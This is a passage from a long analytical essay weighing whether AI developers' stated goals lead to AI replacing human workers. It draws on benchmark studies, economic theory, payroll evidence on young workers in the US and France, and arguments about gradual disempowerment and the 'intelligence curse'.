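Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains this better than economic value does. Researchers write tests for work that is easy to describe and check. They can check a program by running tests on it, but it may take years to find out whether a manager was right to open a second factory.

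This is evidence against a strong version of the second premise. A company that followed the charter closely and measured work by pay would probably test AI on management early, since managers earn so much in total. But the number of tasks in a field doesn't show how seriously developers take the results, and academics, not the companies with the targets, wrote many of these benchmarks. The emphasis on programming might even follow from a different target, OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher, which would spend most of its time writing and running code.

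In one clear case, a target also shaped a test. OpenAI built GDPval to measure economically valuable work. Although it has only 220 tasks, it covered the widest range of skills of the 43 benchmarks and tied for the widest range of fields.

Training is more direct evidence than testing, because it changes what a model can do. Much of it now takes place in reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. Mathematics and coding environments came first, but demand is now growing for environments that simulate ordinary office work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and finding things in Salesforce, a customer-records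 program. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

AI companies are therefore paying to train models on a growing share of what office workers do. The second premise predicts this, but so does the simpler theory that they want to sell AI to offices. Comparing companies with different targets can help separate the two theories. Thinking Machines' collaborative model suggests that targets can make a difference. But OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI describe their targets quite differently, yet all three sell agents that do computer work on their own. Targets probably influence some tests and research programmes, while customer demand accounts for more of what the largest companies build.

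### Whether testing AI alone produces substitutes

Developers may build substitutes for people without meaning to, if they mostly measure how well AI does by itself. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, call this the "Replacement Paradigm". A typical benchmark compares the score of an AI system working alone with that of a person working alone. The system gets no credit for asking a useful question, admitting that it is unsure or teaching its user something, so developers have little reason to improve those abilities. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, likewise propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together.

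A model that does better alone can be worse to work with. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, which found that making a model more accurate can make the team of person and model less effective, because people can't tell when to trust it. Imagine a bank whose staff have time to check 20 out of every 100 loan decisions an AI model makes, and who correct every mistake they see. Model A makes 10 mistakes, scattered at random. Model B makes 15, but 12 of them are among the 20 applicants who are self-employed:

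*Model A: 10 mistakes − 2 caught on average = 8 left*

*Model B: 15 mistakes − 12 caught = 3 left*

A benchmark that tested the models alone would rank A first, but the bank would do better with B. If developers compete on that benchmark, they will build more models like A.

Some evidence from training also supports the third premise. In a 2019 study that used the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained to cooperate with people did far better with human partners than agents that had practised only with copies of themselves. This support is limited, because a cooking game is very different from office work and a system that works badly with people isn't necessarily good at replacing them.

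Kulveit and colleagues outline what a better test might look like. Programmers would fix real problems from open-source software projects, some working alone, some working with AI in real time and some handing work back and forth, while AI would also attempt the problems by itself. Researchers could then calculate two different things:

*uplift = team's score − person's score alone*

*synergy = team's score − the better of the two scores alone*

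The difference matters a great deal for replacement, as some invented scores out of 100 show:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Better model | 40 | 75 | 76 | 36 | 1 |

The better model gives the person more uplift, but the person now adds almost nothing. A company that reported only uplift could advertise ever better collaboration while its users became unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues mainly want researchers to ask how much more a person can achieve with AI, which is a question about uplift. But they also want to measure synergy, and whether people learn from the AI and feel in control of the work.

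Measuring what people add may not protect them from being replaced either. *CentaurEval* (2025) is a benchmark of programming tasks that require a person and AI to work together, with a study of 45 participants. It is meant to help define the skills that programmers need in the age of AI, but also to help in "developing truly autonomous coding agents". Developers can use a list of what people still contribute to decide what to automate next. Amodei says AI companies already look for what their models can't do and train them on it.

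Researchers have practical reasons to test AI alone. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and the results depend on how skilled they are at using AI. People's reactions can also be misleading. *UpBench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of paid work, cites research showing that people who give a system feedback may trust it less even as it becomes more accurate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using cheap solo tests for basic abilities, simulated users to develop ways of collaborating, and real participants only for systems close to release. They accept that simulated users probably don't get tired or make biased judgements as real ones do. They also want to keep solo tests because some systems must work alone, such as a self-driving car that has to drive safely by itself.

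So far, centaur evaluations are mostly a proposal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, describes its own as still in preparation. But AI companies already test people and AI together to assess misuse risks, such as whether a model would help someone design a biological weapon. They could presumably use the same kind of test to find out whether a model helps nurses with their work.

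### One ability, two uses

A more basic objection to the third premise is that the same ability can often either replace a person or help one. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine two tools for aircraft maintenance. One uses a hard-hat camera to guide the wearer through each step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. The other takes readings and photographs from a trained mechanic, suggests which tests to run, fills in the paperwork and provides practice cases. The first tool makes the mechanic's training worthless, while the second makes it more valuable. Yet both need a model with extensive knowledge of aircraft and the ability to interpret images. Most of the difference is in the software around the model and in whom the airline decides to hire.

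The three economists are among the strongest critics of AGI as a goal, but they concede this point. They write that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision for how to use technology. Their examples include food couriers in China, who often have to phone customers to get into a building. This put deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers at a disadvantage. In 2024 a delivery platform added a tool that turned their text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Their reviews caught up with other couriers', and they began to outperform couriers who could hear. A call centre could use much the same speech technology to answer the phone without any staff.

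Wang and colleagues also treat automation and augmentation as compatible. Brand and Burnham argue that high scores on tests like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would mean that people did less of the work by hand and delegated more of it to AI, as programmers already do. In their view, such scores would not mean that AI could do digital professions from end to end.

Some evidence suggests that solo testing hasn't pushed people into using AI as a substitute. In Anthropic figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues, an automatic classifier counted 52 percent of the tasks people did with Claude as augmentation in early 2026, up from 47 percent in 2025. But these figures measure how people worked with Claude on each task, not whether their employers needed fewer workers.

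However, AI has to be more reliable to replace people than to help them. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a tool for experts can be useful even if it is often wrong, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. A system that works unattended has to be right nearly every time. Each improvement in reliability therefore makes AI more suitable for replacing people, and that would be true even if developers had never compared AI with human workers. The third premise may well become true over time, but mainly because AI is getting more reliable, not because of what companies say they are building.

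### Contracts and promises

Contracts are the weakest evidence that stated targets commit developers to replacing people. OpenAI and Microsoft have dropped their AGI clause, and even when it was in force, it gave neither company a reason to prefer replacing workers to helping them. The reported $100 billion threshold might have encouraged OpenAI to build whatever earned the most, but products that helped workers could have counted towards it too.

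If the promises in the charter have any effect, they are more likely to slow replacement. Helping a safer competitor would mean giving up a race, and OpenAI also promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". But OpenAI leaves the details of any assistance to "case-by-case agreements", so outsiders would find it difficult to show that the company has broken its word.

### Competition and the direction of technology

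The founders of Mechanize think what developers want makes almost no difference to what gets built. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the choice between AI tools and fully autonomous agents a "false choice", because somebody will build the agents anyway. In their view, people have little control over the order in which technologies are discovered.

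Barnett and colleagues support this with cases where inventors arrived at the same idea independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman each discovered the method still used to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Attempts to hold technology back have also often failed. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but they argue that this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They consider human cloning an exception, but think it proves little because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

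Their argument about AI depends on scale. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to use it in every room, but a thousand robots that clean by themselves can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They concede that AI will augment workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but expect full substitutes to be far more competitive eventually.

If they are right, the argument from stated targets fails even though its conclusion is true. Development would lead to replacement whatever was in OpenAI's charter, and a company that rewrote its mission to favour augmentation would only fall behind one that hadn't.

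The history that Barnett and colleagues cite is better evidence about when inventions appear than about what form they take or how people use them. For example, two people discovered how to smelt aluminium in the same year, but that doesn't show that people had to make drinks cans from it. Barnett and colleagues also allow that regulation can delay a technology, and a 20-year delay would cover most of the remaining career of someone who is now 40. Their own company, Mechanize, depends on effort affecting the timing. Its *How to fully automate software engineering* describes a shortage of realistic training environments as a bottleneck that the company wants to remove. Barnett and colleagues wouldn't see a contradiction, since they think the only real choice is whether to speed up automation. They think people should, because they expect it to bring cures for diseases and enormous wealth.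 They also sell the means of speeding it up, and their essay ends by advertising jobs for software engineers.

Many economists take a less fatalistic view. Under their theory of directed technical change, inventors respond to incentives, so profits, prices and taxes help determine which technologies get developed. In this view, competition is powerful, but what it rewards can change. Brynjolfsson writes that "the future is not preordained", and he treats researchers' goals as only part of the problem, blaming businesspeople and policymakers for the Turing Trap as well. Managers find it easier to cut costs by using a machine for an existing task than to redesign the business around something new.

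Acemoglu and colleagues explain how firms can profit from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a technician earns $90,000 at a firm that depends on their specialised knowledge, but their work would be worth only $60,000 anywhere else. The firm can save $10,000 a year by buying a system that does the same job for $80,000. The technician then takes a job elsewhere and loses $30,000 a year. The economy is $20,000 worse off, because it spends $80,000 on a job the technician could have done at the expense of only $60,000 of other work. The economists cite evidence that firms do aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, and developers who want to sell to those firms will build what the firms ask for.

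AI companies also tend to continue in the direction they started, because those that have learned to build and sell automation software have less reason to risk money on something else. Acemoglu and colleagues think the ideal of AGI makes this worse, and they quote OpenAI's definition to describe that ideal. If investors expect AGI in three years, they won't fund a tool for electricians that takes five years to pay for itself. This seems the most plausible way for a stated target to influence what gets built, though the influence comes from a forecast of when AGI will arrive, not from the definition. The economists admit that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and that their own evidence is anecdotal.

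They propose nine kinds of policy. Among other things, governments could use their health and education spending to buy AI that supports nurses and teachers, and build up the expertise to choose it well. They could also fund research on collaboration, enforce competition law against dominant AI companies, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and protect people whose expertise companies use as training data. This kind of steering has some precedent. After a 2009 law offered American hospitals money for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that didn't, the share that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. But paying hospitals to adopt something is probably easier than persuading firms to give up a cheaper way of working.

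The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker AI in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues define it as technology that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people may lower its price. Education also gives expertise to more people, yet people don't generally call schools anti-worker. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from an American think tank, supports Gans's view and adds that a technology's effects depend on millions of business decisions that no government can plan.

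Gans would rather start by asking what the market has failed to price, as economists did with pollution, and doesn't think most of the nine proposals follow from an answer. Taxes are probably the best candidate for one that does. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each make $1 billion in profit using AI, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government collects much more from the first, because it pays payroll taxes and its workers pay income tax. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Governments could narrow that gap without having to decide which AI products are good for workers.

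## Whether AI that outperforms people replaces them

The fourth premise of the argument about stated targets is that employers who can buy AI that does a job better than the person doing it will choose to replace that person. Economic theory gives a reason to doubt this, even for AI that is better at everything, and payroll records show some of what employers have done since AI became widely available.

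### Comparative advantage

A hypothetical care company needs reports for its regulator and care plans for its clients. In an hour, an AI system can write 10 reports or 4 care plans, and an employee can write 1 report or 2 care plans. The AI system is faster at both, but in the time it takes to write a care plan, it could write 2.5 reports, while the employee could write only half a report in the time they take to write one. The employee therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in care plans, which means giving up the least other work to do a task, even if someone else does every task better.

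So the employee should write care plans. In an hour, the employee can write two plans, which saves the AI system half an hour, enough time for it to write five reports. The employee could have written only one report in that hour.

How much the company would pay for the hour is another matter. If an hour of AI costs $100, a care plan from the AI system costs $25, so an employee who writes two of them in an hour is worth up to $50. If the price of AI falls to $1 an hour, a plan costs 25 cents and the employee is worth at most 50 cents. In general:

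*highest wage worth paying = price of an AI hour × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour)*

When AI outperforms people at every task, a person gets less done in an hour than AI does at any of them. Unless buyers care who did the work, nobody will pay more for an hour of a person's time than for an hour of AI.

| | AI costs $100 an hour | AI costs $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | $10 | 10 cents |
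| Price of a care plan | $25 | 25 cents |
| Most an hour of writing care plans could earn | $50 | 50 cents |
| Hours of work needed to pay $1,000 in rent | 20 | 2,000 |

An hour's pay at the lower wage still buys the employee two care plans or five reports, as it does in the other column, because their prices fall along with the wage. Before AI, an hour's work would have produced only one report. If everything people needed got cheaper in the same way, someone on 50 cents an hour could live better than their parents did.

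But rent won't fall a hundredfold just because the price of office work does, since AI can't make more land in city centers. At 50 cents an hour, the employee would need 2,000 hours to pay a month's rent, and a month has only about 730. The company probably wouldn't offer the job anyway. The wage would be illegal in most rich countries, and the employee's insurance and share of a manager's time would cost more than the work was worth.

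The wage therefore depends heavily on the price of AI, which depends on how scarce it is as well as what it costs to run. Mark Zuckerberg argues that computing will be too valuable to spend on routine work, which implies that the price of an hour of AI work will stay high. If he is right, comparative advantage could support decent wages for a long time. If chipmakers eventually build enough capacity for both cancer research and routine work such as insurance claims, the work left for people could pay very badly, or too little for anyone to live on.

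### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind defines AGI as machines that can do every economically useful task more productively than people. This is stricter than the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at only most work. Susskind argues that even these machines would leave people some work to do. He describes three limits to automation and acknowledges the weakness of each.

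He calls the first "general equilibrium limits", which is comparative advantage applied to a whole economy after wages and prices have had time to adjust. It is wasteful to leave people idle when they could produce something, even if machines could produce more. He objects that there may be little work left for people and that the pay may be terrible. In one of his own models, workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model has a better outcome for workers, but only if new tasks keep emerging in which people have the comparative advantage.

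"Preference limits" apply where customers care about having a person do something, not only about the result. Susskind's best example is chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov wondered whether professional chess would survive, and hoped it would do so through games where a person and a computer play as a team. Computers have since become so strong that it isn't clear a human partner adds anything. But ordinary chess between people is more popular than it has been for decades, because spectators want to see what a human mind can do. Similarly, someone who is dying may want company from a person who can feel for them, not just from a machine that correctly identifies their mood.

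Preferences for human workers can change, though, and people will give them up for enough in return. People once said they valued a friendly cashier, but many of them then used the automatic checkout. Susskind doubts that anyone would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became. A preference for human performers can also sustain an activity without employing many people. Millions of people play chess, but very few make a living from it.

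Finally, "moral limits" apply where people think a human being *ought* to do the task. They may believe that only a person should sentence a criminal or decide to fire a weapon, for instance because only a person can be held responsible. Susskind also includes the work of making sure that AI acts on human values. How well these limits hold depends on the reason behind them. If an automated court convicted half as many innocent people, those who want human judges partly because they make fewer mistakes would have to reconsider, but not those who think every defendant is owed judgment by a fellow human. Even they might accept one judge signing off on a hundred cases a day in place of ten judges hearing ten each.

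The limits give more reassurance that people will have something to do than that most of them will have a job that pays. They also concern a future in which AI can do everything. For today's AI, it helps to look at how people and firms use it.

### How people use Claude

Anthropic's *Economic Index* is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. An AI model sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and takes the result. In a "feedback loop", the user does little more than ask for changes, for example to make an email more casual. The other three, which count as augmentation, are working with Claude over several rounds, getting Claude to check the user's own work, and learning.

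Anthropic (2026) classified 52 percent of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. Automation had been slightly ahead in the previous report. According to PPC Land, augmentation rose to 53 percent in February 2026. These figures don't show people steadily handing over more of their tasks as the models improve.

Businesses can connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model without anyone typing them. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business uses of the API as automation. That share partly reflects the API's design, since a program that sends a thousand invoices to a model overnight has no user to discuss them with.

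The 77 percent figure may be out of date. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that automation had fallen sharply in API traffic. The fall may not mean that businesses were using AI more collaboratively, because much of that traffic now came from Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. The same report found that at least two highly automated uses had doubled their share in three months. One was sales outreach, including finding likely customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

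Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more, but the March report found the opposite. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to go back and forth with Claude and less likely to simply hand tasks over. Their conversations also succeeded more often, even on the same kinds of task. They may have learned that working with Claude gets better results, or people who got poor results may have quit before reaching six months.

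These percentages are shares of conversations, not jobs, and each conversation counts once however much time it saves. Fewer than half of the Claude.ai conversations in February were about work, since 42 percent were personal and 12 percent were for coursework.

The classifier also doesn't measure who loses work. Suppose a shopkeeper learns to do the accounts with Claude, asking questions and correcting mistakes. This counts as augmentation, even though a bookkeeper may lose a client as a result. If the bookkeeper tells Claude to reformat a spreadsheet and then moves on to something else, that counts as automation, but the bookkeeper still has the job.

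In a survey linked to the June 2026 report, Anthropic polled about 9,700 regular users. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing a job above 60 percent. The people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be because enthusiasts delegate more. Another possible explanation is that the people who hand over the work are often not the ones who used to do it.

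### Young workers and the jobs they don't get

US payroll records support the users' worry about junior colleagues, although firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

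Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by 4 percent. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. By June 2026, young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others:

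*shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19 percent*

The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. They didn't let more of them go, and departures fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

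The researchers also used Anthropic's index to separate occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the automating occupations but was flat or rising in the others, where workers over 40 did slightly better. This is the most direct evidence for the fourth premise, because it links lower employment to automation specifically. Using the index this way is also much better than reading its percentages as shares of jobs.

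Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, and they tested several other explanations. Leaving out technology firms or computing occupations made little difference, and neither did allowing for exposure to higher interest rates. But allowing for how many workers had degrees halved the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or the adjustment may hide part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

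The timing is also ambiguous. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT. But they were back at about their earlier position by late 2022, when a simple return to normal should have stopped, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.

Another reason for caution is that a national survey found a gap of only 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 in ADP's payroll data. The survey gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations.

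The gap is small relative to the whole economy. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. If AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would come to about 1 percent of employment in these firms.

### France and Britain

French records show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares permanent hires of young people across occupations that differ in how easily generative AI can do or assist with the tasks. The comparison covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, hiring has fallen more in occupations where AI can more easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports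 a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

Fewer contracts ended, too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. People can also be employed without a permanent contract, so a fall of 75,000 contracts doesn't mean 75,000 more young people were out of work.

Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links the decline to remote work, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. That is what one would expect if AI were becoming Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. The American study gives this idea less support, because young people in exposed occupations did worse even in jobs that couldn't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

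Researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But a weak labour market hurts newcomers first whatever the cause, because people who already have jobs can keep them. The American and French studies partly account for this by comparing exposed occupations with others, though a slump that hit office work hardest could still look like an effect of AI.

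### Customer service

If AI replaces people, customer service should be among the first occupations affected. Much of the work is separate conversations that a firm can record and check, and Anthropic's API data include a lot of automated customer service. SIEPR uses the same payroll data as Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare customer service representatives by age. Employment fell among the young ones but held fairly steady or grew among the older ones.

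A firm that could hand the whole job to AI would have little reason to keep its older staff. Keeping older staff while hiring fewer beginners is consistent with AI taking over the simpler enquiries that beginners used to handle, but the same pattern would appear if firms had stopped hiring for some other reason.

### More code than software

Another test of the premise is whether AI lets a firm produce the same output with fewer people, which depends on what counts as output. Chen and Stratton found that faster coding didn't bring a matching increase in software, and that when programmers used coding agents, review by colleagues was the bottleneck. If AI let a firm's programmers write two and a half times as much code but the firm released only 25 percent more software, its output would have grown much more when measured in code than in software released.

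Going by releases, a firm with 100 programmers would still need 80 to do the same work (100 ÷ 1.25). A manager who looked only at code might conclude that 40 were enough (100 ÷ 2.5), but a firm that cut its staff to 40 couldn't keep up its releases. The extra code that wasn't released might consist of drafts, experiments and changes awaiting review.

Even if the firm needs 80 people, however, the staffing formula from the first section implies that demand for its software would have to grow by 25 percent to keep all 100 employed.

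Anthropic's staff have a similar bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents interacting with employees were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. But reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even the non-technical employees half the working week. Some employees built tools to keep track of the agents, which is work that didn't exist before.

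Anthropic also hired for a smaller share of junior technical positions, and its managers now care more about judgement and independence than about technical knowledge. Other firms might be heading the same way, or Anthropic's experience might be weak evidence about them, since few firms have staff who build the AI they use.

*Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 of Anthropic's customers. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles. Companies have reason to understate layoffs, and Anthropic has reason to prefer the gentler account. Still, their account agrees with the payroll records from two countries, which were collected for other purposes.

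### The labour share

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, more of the economy's income would probably go to the owners of capital and less to workers. In the United States, workers' share has been falling, with interruptions, since about 1970, roughly half a century before ChatGPT was released.

The labour share of income can also fall without AI taking over anyone's work. If total pay rises by 4 percent while total income rises by 6 percent, a labour share of 50 percent drops to about 49.1 percent, even if everyone keeps their job and gets a raise. Profits might grow faster than pay because large firms face little competition or because unions have become weaker.

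The AI boom may contribute to a fall in labour's share of income even if AI replaces no workers. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose as they age. Data centres contain many expensive chips that become obsolete within a few years. As firms build more data centres, depreciation takes up a larger share of income and pay takes up a smaller one. A falling labour share is therefore consistent with replacement but is poor evidence of it.

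### How fast organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer an explanation for why such capable AI has had modest effects. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, had argued that in many fields, especially where safety matters, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

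Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it hasn't. In their own tests of AI research, for example, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This gap would help explain why more code hasn't brought a matching increase in software. A programmer can quickly check whether code runs, but judging whether a product is worth releasing is much harder.

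Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the bottlenecks as a reason to relax. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether trials could safely be faster. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Removing these bottlenecks would have both benefits and drawbacks for workers, because the rules and habits that delay a useful technology may also keep taxi drivers employed, and institutions that adapted well to AI would use more of it.

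The strongest reply is Amodei's argument that new firms with few workers can take business from old ones that are slow to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI are leaner and employ a larger proportion of senior staff. Their main sample would mostly miss this, because it follows firms that already existed in 2021. They got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but their data come from ADP, which has few very small clients. The data could also miss new jobs as well as lost ones, since Americans have been starting far more businesses than before the pandemic.

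A second part of the reply is that some bottlenecks are temporary limits of the technology. Employees at Anthropic have to monitor their agents partly because the agents still make mistakes. If models become reliable enough for a firm to stop checking most of their work, human attention will no longer limit output, and the firm can change quickly without a major reorganisation. Somebody will still have to decide what is worth doing, as Kapoor and colleagues could answer, but that may not take many people.

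Much of this disagreement is about timing. If firms take 30 years to adopt AI, most people now in exposed jobs can retire from them and young people can choose something else, but neither group can do so if adoption takes five years.

### Replacement without layoffs

Anyone who looks only for layoffs can easily underrate the fourth premise. Suppose a bank has ten junior analysts, two of whom leave each year, and it gives their work to AI instead of hiring successors. After five years it has no junior analysts, though it hasn't dismissed anyone. This is still replacement, but the people who lose out are those who would have been hired.

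Something like this seems to have begun in some American and French offices. It mainly affects young people, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. Experienced workers, often in the same occupations, have mostly kept their jobs. So the evidence supports a weak version of the premise, that some firms will use AI in place of some of the people they would otherwise have hired, but not the strong version, that firms will replace people wherever AI can do the work.

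However, nobody has tested the premise on the kind of AI the companies say they are building. Nearly all models in 2026 still needed an experienced person to direct them and check their work, and such models can raise that person's value. AI that could also do the directing and checking may not have the same effect.

Economic models suggest that the result could change abruptly. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models jobs as bundles of tasks. Unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise even when AI doubles the normal rate of growth. In the scenarios with faster growth than any economy has ever had, wages and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers, although society as a whole is far richer. These results depend on what the user assumes about AI's abilities and adoption, so they aren't forecasts. But they show how employment figures could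 stay reassuring for several more years and large losses could still follow.

An early sign of that change would be a gap opening among experienced workers or a clear rise in the number of people leaving exposed jobs. Neither had appeared in the ADP records by June 2026.

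## What replacing human work could do to human control

The young people who miss out on office jobs lose pay and experience, but their countries still depend on human work. People have influence over governments and companies partly because those institutions need them. Some researchers worry that if human work were no longer needed, people might lose their influence as well as their wages, perhaps permanently, which the researchers call disempowerment.

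### Why institutions serve people

A year before criticising the way researchers test AI, Jan Kulveit helped set out this broader worry. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system rebelled and nobody seized power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
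2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies lobby governments.
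6. If enough of this happens together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case can't keep themselves alive.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so companies mostly get rich by making things that people want. Most people can buy those things because somebody pays them to work. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would cater to those owners instead. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves other purposes. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable.

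Governments need people too, as taxpayers and as soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, the pupils later earn an extra $5 billion, and it taxes wages at 30 percent. If AI then takes over so much work that the same schooling adds only $1 billion to their earnings, the sums change:

*before: $5 billion × 0.3 − $1 billion = $0.5 billion gained*

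*after: $1 billion × 0.3 − $1 billion = $0.7 billion lost*

The government may still pay for schools because voters want them or because it thinks education is good in itself, but it no longer makes money by doing so.

The argument about culture is less familiar. In the past, a harmful movement that ruined its followers eventually ran out of people to spread its ideas. If AI systems write and circulate most of what people read, those ideas could keep spreading even as the movement's followers were ruined.

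### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, concentrate on money and compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need productive citizens, so it has little financial reason to educate them or keep them healthy. Economists have found that countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern they call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth more than $24 trillion in the ground, yet about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. (Decades of war explain much of that too.)

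Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. An oil state also still needs people to run its ministries and army. AI could do that work too, and it wouldn't run out.

Drago and Laine expect firms to replace human workers through "pyramid replacement". A firm first hires fewer beginners, then stops hiring them, then lets junior staff go and works upwards until only the top executives are left. The American and French employment records look rather like the beginning of this process, although they can't show that the later stages will follow. Drago and Laine also argue that even if parents prefer human teachers, that preference won't be enough to keep those teachers employed, because somebody has to pay for the school.

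They also use military history to argue that technology affects whom rulers have to please. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron let rulers arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. An army of machines could concentrate them again.

### Which steps depend on replacement

Both arguments depend partly on people no longer being needed, but some of what they describe could happen even if everyone kept their job.

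| Step in the argument | Would it happen if AI only augmented people? |
|---|---|
| Most people lose the income that makes companies serve them | No, because they would still earn wages |
| Governments lose their financial reason to educate people | No, because better-educated workers would still pay more tax |
| Soldiers and officials can no longer stop a ruler by refusing orders | Partly, because a ruler would need fewer of them |
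| Politicians and officials approve whatever AI recommends | Yes |
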